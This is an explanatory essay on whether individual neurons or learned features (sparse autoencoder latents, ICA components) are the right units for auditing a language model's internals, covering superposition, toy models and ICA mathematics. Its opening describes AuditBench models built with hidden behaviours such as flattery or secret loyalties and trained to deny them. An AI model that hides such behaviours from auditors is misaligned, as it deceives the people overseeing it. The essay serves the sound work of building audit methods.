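# Is the neuron the right unit for auditing a model's internals?

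## What a neuron is, and what an audit of internals looks for

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs by examining the numbers inside a network rather than the text it produces. One use for it is auditing. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) define an alignment audit as an investigation of an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviours. They built 56 language models for practising audits, each with a planted behaviour such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to it.

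An auditor can test a model with prompts alone or examine its internals. Prompting did better overall in the AuditBench tests, but in principle it can show only that a behaviour is present and cannot prove that it is absent. For example, a model with a secret loyalty may look normal in every conversation that stays off the subject. Developers have started to examine internals as well. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes an alignment assessment in which the company tried several interpretability methods as practical tools.

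The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) divides the study of a model's internals into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. A bad choice of parts undermines both later steps. The parts can be neurons, which are units already in the model, or learned features, which are patterns that spread over many neurons. To find these features, an analyst trains a second algorithm, usually a sparse autoencoder, on the model's internal numbers. Brain imaging researchers have faced much the same choice since 1998, when they began to separate the mixed signals in brain scans with independent component analysis, a method that looks for statistically independent signals.

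### One token through a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the prediction at the last token, "is", should be "Austin".

The model starts from a stored vector for "is", a list of numbers. The list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that many of these studies use, and can have tens of thousands in large models. This vector begins the residual stream, the running sum that carries information through the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself; every layer reads from it and adds its output back. Each token position has its own stream.

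The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads run in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of information from their streams to the stream at "is". The word "is" by itself gives no hint of Texas. Its stream can get information about Dallas, or about the request for a capital, only through attention.

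The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector x by a matrix W₁, which gives a longer vector, typically four times as long. It applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the longer vector on its own. With the simplest choice, called ReLU, negative entries become zero and the others stay as they are. A second matrix W₂, the down projection, brings the result back to the width of the stream:

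h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

m = W₂h + b₂

Here b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors, h is the MLP's hidden layer, and m is the MLP output, which the block adds to the stream. The next block starts from this sum. (Real models also rescale the stream before each part, which doesn't affect these definitions.) After the last block, the model converts the stream at "is" into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. "Austin" should have the highest logit.

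### Which numbers are neurons

Each neuron is one entry of h, the hidden layer after the nonlinearity and before the down projection, and its value on a given token is its activation. When neuron i is active, it adds a fixed vector, column i of W₂, to the stream, scaled by the activation hᵢ. The MLP output is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. Llama 3, an open model family from Meta, uses a gated variant in which the MLP computes two long vectors, passes one through the nonlinearity, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Each neuron's activation is then one entry of the product, and it can be negative.

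Nothing else in the block is a neuron in this sense. Entry j of the MLP output is a weighted sum over every neuron in the layer, with row j of W₂ as the weights. An entry of the residual stream is even more mixed, because it sums the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the layers below contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

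Much of the literature uses "neuron" more loosely, which affects what its results show. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, call any coordinate of a model's internal vectors a "neuron", whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. They compared learned features with coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made their main comparison in the residual stream, although they noted that there is little reason to expect features to line up with its coordinates. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did study true neurons, the 512 hidden units of a one-layer transformer.

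In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a fair point about the mismatch. If learned features outperform the coordinates of the residual stream, that is good evidence against those coordinates but only weak evidence about neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that sorts interpretability research by the unit it uses, argues more broadly that discussions of mechanism often don't define their basic causal units.

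For each token, a layer with 512 neurons produces 512 activations, which define a point in a 512-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights, one per neuron, and its strength on a token is the weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activations 3 and 4. The direction (1, 0) has strength 3, which is the first neuron's activation. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and draws on both neurons. Each neuron corresponds to one direction, but most directions combine several neurons, so a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron.

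A basis is a set of directions that serves as coordinate axes, and the same point has different coordinates in different bases. The residual stream's basis is arbitrary in principle, because one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The hidden layer of an MLP can't be rotated this way because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so researchers say it has a privileged basis. In practice, though, some coordinates of real residual streams have unusually large values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes these to Adam, the algorithm used to train the models.

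### Reading a unit and intervening on it

Researchers read a unit by recording its activation over many texts and looking for what the texts with high values have in common. They intervene on it by changing its activation while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Language models are convenient subjects for both methods. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

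Reading a unit's activity gives only a correlation. A unit might be active on every mention of Dallas and still play no part in the answer "Austin", because nothing in the later layers depends on it. Interventions, which come in a few forms, can test whether the answer depends on the unit.

Ablation removes a unit's contribution. The crude version sets the activation to zero, but the unit may rarely take that value, and later layers then receive input unlike any they had in training. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to its average over a dataset, which keeps the usual level and removes whatever was specific to the input. One can also ablate a direction. Cunningham and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that was active on apostrophes, and reduced the stream's component along it until the direction was no longer active. The score of "s", a token one would expect after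 an apostrophe, dropped most.

An auditor can also replace a unit's value with its value from another input. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the model runs once on "The teachers" and once on "The teacher", and the experimenter overwrites one unit's value in the singular run with its value from the plural run. The experimenter then measures the change in log P("are") − log P("is"). If this changes a lot, the unit strongly influences the choice of verb.

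Steering turns a unit up or down. For a neuron, this means multiplying its activation by a number, where 0 silences the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles its activation. Arora and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 on one neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose automatically generated description mentions the word "is" in connection with state capitals. On a majority of 50 questions like the Dallas one, steering this neuron alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Steering along a direction means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream. AuditBench, for instance, computed an "honesty" vector from the difference in activations between honest and dishonest responses, and added it at every token position in layer 40.

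An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the unit may be irrelevant or another part of the model may supply the same information.

### Four demands on a unit

An auditor wants to make claims about a model that hold beyond the examples already examined and that somebody else can check. A unit must therefore meet four requirements: a description that holds on new inputs, a causal effect on behaviour, coverage of what the model computes, and the same answer when a second auditor repeats the work. Bricken and colleagues set much the same standards of description, effect and coverage for a good decomposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods, including repeatability, which it calls stability.

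The description has to hold for texts that the auditor did not use to write it, including unusual ones written to break it. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An auditor who saw only the Korean examples would label it "Korean text", and an alarm based on that label would go off on HTTP requests. Barez and colleagues suggest testing an explanation directly with people, by measuring how much more often they predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it.

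Barez and colleagues divide causal effect into necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when one ablates the unit, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 gives a necessity of 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when one ablates everything else. Specificity compares the effect on the behaviour in question with the effect on other behaviours. Without it, the necessity score can mislead badly, because a unit whose removal wrecks all of the model's output will look necessary for deception, spelling and any other behaviour tested.

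Coverage is the fraction of the model's computation that the units together account for. A common way to measure it is to rebuild a layer's activations from the units, run the model on the rebuilt activations, and see how much of its performance returns. If the prediction loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 5.0 with the layer ablated and 3.2 with the rebuilt layer, the units recover (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0), or 90%. Coverage matters most when an audit finds nothing, because failing to find a unit for deception is weak evidence that the model has no such mechanism if the units leave out much of the layer. Even 90% may be less reassuring than it sounds, since a behaviour that appears in one conversation in a million barely changes the average loss and could depend entirely on the missing 10%.

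A finding is repeatable if it survives changes that should not matter, such as a different random seed, slightly different settings, or a paraphrased prompt. To test a method that learns its units, an auditor can run it with several seeds, match the units from each pair of runs, and average their similarity. Neurons have an advantage here, because neuron 8,079 in layer 23 is the same neuron for everyone who opens the model. Two auditors can still disagree about which neurons matter for a behaviour, or about what to call them.

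The demands also conflict. A neuron-by-neuron account of how a network turns inputs into outputs is perfectly accurate, as *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) observes, but it is far longer than necessary and its parts are hard to describe. One could also enlarge a set of learned units until each data point had its own unit, but this would reconstruct the activations very well without explaining anything about the model.

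### The two candidates

Early work on artificial networks borrowed the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the individual nerve cell is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Neurons take no extra work to obtain, are part of the actual computation, and together account for everything an MLP layer does. They do not account for attention, which needs its own units, but MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The main objection to neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Arora and colleagues think researchers gave up on neurons too early, and that it would be prudent to learn all they can from neurons before turning to other units.

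A neuron has several meanings, and a sparse autoencoder is meant to provide units that each have a single clear one. It rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a much larger set that it has learned from data. Bricken and colleagues focused mostly on a version that describes 512 neurons with 4,096 directions. Much of the recent literature calls these units latents and keeps "feature" for whatever the network really represents, which a latent may or may not match. An auditor who uses latents is inspecting an approximation of the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that when Gao and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to the level of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The latents also depend on the training run, so a second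 auditor who trained the autoencoder differently might get different ones.

Auditors who prefer latents assume that latents are easier to describe than the model's actual neurons, and that this benefit outweighs any loss of coverage and repeatability. Those who stay with neurons assume they can work around the neurons' mixed meanings.

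## Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

The nonlinearity in an MLP layer pushes training towards giving each feature its own neuron. But when the layer has fewer neurons than features to represent, training is also pushed towards spreading many features over the same few neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied both pressures in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely.

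### Why a neuron might have a single meaning

The case for neurons rests on the privileged basis, which the hidden layer has but the residual stream lacks. Rotating a vector before applying ReLU can change the result, even if the rotation is reversed afterward. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

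An MLP can transform a feature nonlinearly only at its neurons. For example, a layer can compute the absolute value of a feature x with two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If a second feature y also feeds into these neurons, they compute ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(−x − y), so the result for x depends on y. Giving x its own neurons avoids this.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that a privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Many early neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, do line up with features, including some that detect curves. Elhage and colleagues found that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

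### More features than dimensions

Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is a proposed explanation for why few neurons respond to only one concept. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but a language model can use many more features than that. Large models store information about little-known people, for example, and presumably about more of them than they have neurons.

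The way out is to accept directions that are only nearly at right angles, since the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. The activation vector is then a sum

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

in which xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its direction, and n is larger than m. Because the directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. Researchers call this interference.

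The word "superposition" also has an older and weaker meaning, that the representation of a combination is the sum of the representations of its parts. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) traced this meaning to a 1990 definition by Paul Smolensky and tested it on an image model. They added the model's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with its activations for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sum matched the combined picture better than chance (p < 10⁻⁵), while the sum of the raw pixels did not (p ≈ 0.88). This is good evidence that activations add up, but it doesn't show that the network has more features than dimensions, because a network with fewer could also pass the test.

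### Three features in two dimensions

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter hidden vector h = Wx and then tries to rebuild the list:

reconstruction = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures h along each of them, and b is a list of constants learned in training. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature.

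Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Each direction has length 1, and each pair overlaps by cos 120° = −1/2. With b = 0 and active features set to 1, the model gives these results:

| Active features | Hidden vector h | Before the ReLU | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
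| Features 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative, so the ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is exact. When two are active, each is reconstructed at half its true value. When all three are active, they cancel, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

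The first hidden coordinate is 1 for feature 1 and −1/2 for each of the others, so it responds to all three features. An analyst who recorded only this coordinate would call it polysemantic. An analyst who knew the three directions could still identify whichever feature was present from the full hidden vector.

Strictly, this coordinate is not a neuron, because the ReLU acts on the output and not on h. Rotating all three directions by 90 degrees would leave WᵀW and every reconstruction unchanged, but the first coordinate would no longer respond to feature 1, only to the other two. Showing what happens to real neurons requires a toy model with a nonlinearity on the hidden layer, and Elhage and colleagues also trained models of this kind.

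The −1/2 entries in WᵀW are also misleading, since they look like connections between features but exist only because the features share space. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such weights as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model more broadly.

### Why sharing pays when features are rare

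Suppose each of the three features independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Without sharing, the model can give two features a dimension each and drop the third, for which it always outputs the average value, p. The expected squared error is then p(1 − p).

With the 120-degree arrangement, errors occur only when features coincide. Each of the three pairs is active without the third feature with probability p²(1 − p), at a squared error of 1/2. All three are active with probability p³, at a squared error of 3. The expected error is

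(3/2)p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = (3/2)(p² + p³)

which is smaller than p(1 − p) whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 1/2, sharing is the worse choice, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. At p = 1/10 it is better, 0.017 against 0.09, and at p = 1/100 its error is about 65 times smaller. Dropping a feature costs something every time that feature appears, which happens at rate p, while sharing costs something only when two features collide, which happens at a rate of about p².

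Without the ReLU, this trade would not be worthwhile, because a single active feature would give (1, −1/2, −1/2), and the interference would add error on every input that isn't empty. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear model never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a smaller case, in which two features point in opposite directions along a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as they become rare, while the best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either. An auditor who tests for a feature with a linear readout can therefore get a poor score even when the network has stored that feature well.

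Packing directions more tightly also produces positive interference. Five directions spaced evenly in a plane form a pentagon, and neighbours 72 degrees apart overlap by about 0.31. A ReLU alone does not remove this interference because it is positive. A negative bias can remove it, but also weakens the true signal.

Shi and colleagues collect limits on how far features can be packed into a layer. If at most k of d features are active at once, a suitable layer can store all d with a width proportional to k log(d/k), but the decoder must solve an optimisation problem for each input. If the decoder is a single linear map, the layer's width must grow nearly as k². Computing new features requires more width than storing existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise conjunctions, such as "French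 and legal". With width m, the list can have at most on the order of m²/log m entries, whereas the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with m.

### What the toy networks learned

Training produced these arrangements. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and every feature active on every input, the network represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, four formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. In a larger version with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features began to overlap first.

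Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how rare the features were and making the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. Depending on these settings, a network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in the same dimension, and the switch between these outcomes was abrupt. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results. The exact geometry of the features is less trustworthy, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that its neatness is partly peculiar to their toy model.

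Correlations between features also affected the layout. Features that always occurred together took directions at right angles where there was room. Where there wasn't, they lay side by side or collapsed into a single direction that represented both. Features that never occurred together took opposite directions. Models trained on similar data may well group the same features together, so an auditor can't rely on comparing several models to expose polysemantic neurons, as they could if the groupings were random.

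With a ReLU on the hidden layer, the toy networks have true neurons, and these can be clean or mixed. Elhage and colleagues gave ten features to five neurons:

| How often each feature is active | What the five neurons represent |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | One feature each; the other five features are dropped |
| 20% to 50% | Three neurons have one feature each; two neurons share three more |
| 5% to 8% | Eight features, and every neuron is polysemantic |
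| 4% or less | All ten features, each as a pair of neurons |

This network didn't need its hidden ReLU, which only made it harder to copy the input. The researchers therefore set a task that does need one, computing absolute values, with 100 features and 40 neurons. When features were active 30% of the time, each neuron represented one feature. At 1%, neurons for the most important features still tended to represent only one, while others represented many. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

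Many of the mixed neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's highest activations come from its main feature, and the others appear only at lower levels. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in real language models often behave this way. An auditor who describes a neuron from its top examples can therefore end up with a description that looks consistent but misses most of what the neuron responds to.

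Because the mixing depends on training, a change in training might remove it. In the toy networks, a penalty on hidden activations does so but raises the loss. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, describe toy networks with enough neurons for every feature and a training method that gives each neuron one meaning. They suggest that, at least in some limits, this may not raise the loss. Elhage and colleagues expect it to raise the loss substantially in a language model with a fixed number of neurons, because so many of the model's features are very rare.

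### Evidence from language models

The toy results show that superposition can happen, but they don't measure how much of it a given language model contains. Some observations of real networks are consistent with them. The toy model predicts more mixing where features are rarer, and InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific. In transformers, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this layer sorts out the different meanings of a token, such as "die" in English and in German, and each of those meanings is rare.

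More direct evidence comes from a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review. They trained classifiers to detect more than a hundred properties of text from the activations of Pythia models, with each classifier using only a few neurons. In early layers, single neurons that responded to a particular compound word also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data. Superposition should produce this pattern, in which a combination of neurons identifies a feature that no single neuron identifies cleanly. The result doesn't prove superposition, because the study didn't try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, and the neurons might have been detecting finer features that happen to occur together in the compound.

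The same study also found evidence for the opposite case in middle layers, where individual neurons detected contexts such as French text or program code. Ablating one French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. This suggests that a neuron can detect French well and still have little effect on the larger model's predictions.

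Liu and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey, studied the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. The matrix has one direction per vocabulary token, and there are many more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Their toy model predicts that under strong superposition the loss falls roughly as 1/m as the width m grows, because the average squared overlap between directions shrinks at that rate. Across open language models, they fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The match is encouraging, but they treated each token as one feature and did not measure the MLP layers, where the neurons are.

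### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles, and a rotation separates them perfectly.

Chance can also mix features, even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that random starting weights can cause several features to end up on the same neuron, and that noise or a training penalty favouring sparse activity can then keep them there. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reported that some activation functions produce more polysemantic neurons than others in the toy model.

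The remedy depends on why a neuron responds to several concepts. If the features are rotated relative to the neurons, an analyst needs no more directions than there are neurons. If the features landed on the same neuron by chance, a change in training might separate them. Only superposition requires a search for more directions than the layer has dimensions. To establish superposition, Shi and colleagues require that the feature directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The stronger claim also requires more recoverable features than the layer has dimensions. A list of neurons that respond to several concepts does not establish any of these conditions. According to the survey, nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

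### Features that are not single directions

Everything so far assumes that a feature is one direction with one strength, but networks could store information differently. Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into one. It rounds the first down to one decimal place and puts the second in the digits after it, so 0.4 and 0.7 become 0.47. No direction recovers the second number. The researchers doubt that models use such schemes widely, because most of a network's computation is linear and later layers would have to unpack the numbers before using them.

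An experiment on a model that plays the board game Othello tested this view. Researchers could recover the state of each square from the model's activations with a small neural network, but not with a linear readout, which looked like evidence against features as directions. Chris Olah, one of the toy-model researchers, argued that the model might be using different features. Neel Nanda then found, in work summarised in another comment on the paper, that a linear readout succeeds if it classifies pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's" instead of black or white. Editing the activations along these directions also changed the model's moves. The result favours linear features, but it also shows that a test can fail because the analyst has chosen the wrong property.

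Some features seem to need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found days, months and years arranged in circles within two-dimensional subspaces of language models. A circle suits these concepts because moving forward three months is the same rotation from any starting month. Replacing the activations in these subspaces changed the models' answers on two tasks. In a counting task, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a quantity that varies along a curve, and the directions of a sparse autoencoder split that curve into separate pieces. An auditor who sees only the pieces could label each one correctly and still miss the quantity that connects them.

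The circles have another possible explanation. If each month tends to appear in text with its neighbours, the correlations between the twelve months form a cycle. After removing what all the months have in common, the best two-dimensional summary of these correlations is a circle, even if each month is a separate one-dimensional feature. Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained toy models on correlated data and found clusters and cycles like those in language models when the layer was narrow or when training penalised large weights. Overlap between correlated features helped these models reconstruct their inputs, because each feature's presence was evidence for the others.

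The replacement experiments show that the model uses the two-dimensional subspace, but it would do so whether the subspace held one circular feature or twelve compressed ones. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues regard the interpretation of the circles as contested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts are directions from the strong claim that all are, and reports counterexamples to the strong claim in some models. Superposition requires only the weak claim. Researchers don't yet know how many of a language model's features aren't directions.

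## How independent component analysis separates mixed signals

If a layer's activations are sums of features along unknown directions, an analyst has to work out both the directions and the features' strengths from the sums alone. Signal processing has an older version of this problem. When two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices, with weights that depend on where the people and the microphones are. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights.

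Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write the model as

x = As

where s lists the values of the sources (here the voices) at one moment, x lists the sensor readings, and A is the mixing matrix. Column j of A gives the strength with which source j reaches each sensor. Placing the readings from every moment side by side gives X = AS, in which each row of X is one sensor's recording and each row of S is one source. The analyst has only X. If A is square and invertible, there is an unmixing matrix W = A⁻¹ that recovers the sources as s = Wx, so the task is to find W.

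No method can determine the scale, sign or order of the sources from X alone. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves X unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both or reordering the sources along with their columns. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of 1, and ignore the order and the signs.

ICA's main assumption is that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose a pair of signals takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero.

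### Centring, whitening and rotating

Hyvärinen and Oja start with two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives each a variance of 1. The pairs (s₁, s₂) fill a square when plotted. They then mix the sources into x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂. The points (x₁, x₂) fill a parallelogram whose edges run along the columns of the mixing matrix A, (2, 2) and (3, 1), and x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of about 0.87.

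The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each sensor's average. The second is whitening, a linear transformation that makes the readings uncorrelated with variance 1. If the covariance matrix of the readings is UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are directions at right angles and D holds the variance along each, the whitened data are

x̃ = U D^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but the square is usually tilted. The angle of the tilt is the only unknown left, down from four in the original 2 × 2 mixing matrix. With n sources, whitening cuts the unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, so Hyvärinen and Oja describe it as solving half of the problem.

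Whitened data stay uncorrelated after any rotation, so correlations can't identify the rotation that separates the signals. The third step instead looks for the rotation that makes the outputs as independent as possible, which is nearly the same as making them as far from Gaussian as possible.

### Finding the angle

Independent component analysis avoids Gaussian outputs because, by the central limit theorem, sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A mixture of two sources is usually closer to Gaussian than either source, so the least Gaussian outputs should be the sources.

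Excess kurtosis is one measure of how far a signal's distribution is from Gaussian. For a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is E[y⁴] − 3, where E means the average over the data. It is 0 for a Gaussian signal, −1.2 for a uniform signal, and usually positive for a signal that is mostly near zero with occasional large values.

Suppose the analyst tries an output at an angle θ from the first source, y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ. The excess kurtosis of a sum of independent terms (here with total variance 1) is the sum of their separate contributions, and each weight enters to the fourth power:

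kurt(y) = −1.2 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

| Angle | Output | Uniform sources | Gaussian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Source 1 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 22.5° | Mostly source 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 45° | Equal mixture | −0.6 | 0 |
| 67.5° | Mostly source 2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 90° | Source 2 | −1.2 | 0 |

The analyst doesn't know θ in advance, but can measure the kurtosis of the output at each rotation and stop where it is most extreme. The same values recur at 180° and 270°, where the outputs are the sources with their signs flipped. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that for any number of independent sources, no mixture with variance 1 has a larger absolute kurtosis than the most extreme source, and that only an unmixed source can reach that value unless every source has zero kurtosis.

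If the sources are Gaussian, independent component analysis can't find the rotation that separates them. Two independent Gaussian signals with variance 1 form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so using a better measure than kurtosis wouldn't help.

Kurtosis has its own weaknesses. Forré gives the example of a signal that is 0 two thirds of the time, a one sixth of the time, and −a one sixth of the time. Its excess kurtosis is exactly 0, although it is not Gaussian. Kurtosis also raises every reading to the fourth power, so a few faulty readings can dominate the result.

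### What Infomax and FastICA optimise

Two of the best-known ICA algorithms use other measures. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski introduced Infomax in *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995), and used it to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers. Infomax passes each output through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. It then adjusts W to maximise the joint entropy of the squeezed outputs, a measure of how evenly they spread over the available space. For two outputs,

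joint entropy = entropy of y₁ + entropy of y₂ − mutual information

where the mutual information is zero only if the outputs are independent. The joint entropy is therefore highest when the squeezed points cover the whole square evenly, and they can do so only if the outputs are independent.

The ideal curve is the cumulative distribution of the source, which the analyst doesn't know. The curve doesn't have to match it exactly, but Hyvärinen and Oja warn that the results can be completely wrong if the analyst chooses a curve for a spiky source and the real one is flat, or the reverse. The usual logistic curve suits spiky sources such as speech, so it would be a poor choice for the two uniform sources above.

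FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja developed, instead maximises an approximation to negentropy. The negentropy of a signal y is the entropy of a Gaussian signal with the same variance minus the entropy of y. Among all signals with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so negentropy is zero for a Gaussian signal and positive for any other. Negentropy is hard to compute exactly, so FastICA approximates it using the squared difference between the average of some function G(y) and the average of G for a Gaussian signal. A common choice for G is log cosh, which grows much more slowly than the fourth power and so gives outliers less influence.

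The algorithm starts with a random direction w in the whitened data and repeats the update

w ← E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w

where g is the derivative of G. After each update, it rescales w to length 1. The version based on kurtosis, with g(u) = u³, shows why this is fast. If one writes w in terms of the sources, each update cubes the weight on every source and multiplies it by that source's kurtosis. With two uniform sources and a start at 30°, the angle falls to about 11° after one update, 0.4° after two, and less than a ten-thousandth of a degree after three. With Gaussian sources, the kurtosis is zero and the update returns a vector of zeros, which has no direction at all.

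To find a second component, FastICA repeats the search at right angles to the first. It can also update all the directions together.

Infomax is designed to make the outputs less dependent, and FastICA is designed to make each one less Gaussian. For uncorrelated outputs with variance 1, these aims coincide, because the mutual information equals a constant minus the sum of the negentropies. But both algorithms return components even when the data don't fit the model. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if there are no independent sources, the search still ends at the least Gaussian directions. These directions may be worth examining, but they don't necessarily correspond to anything that generated the data.

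### When the answer is unique

A model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so no algorithm can recover μ and σ separately, however many tosses it is given.

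Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that when the mixing matrix A in linear ICA is square and invertible, the data determine it up to the order, sign and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, trace this result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem of the 1950s. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent sources are independent of each other, every source with a nonzero weight in both must be Gaussian.

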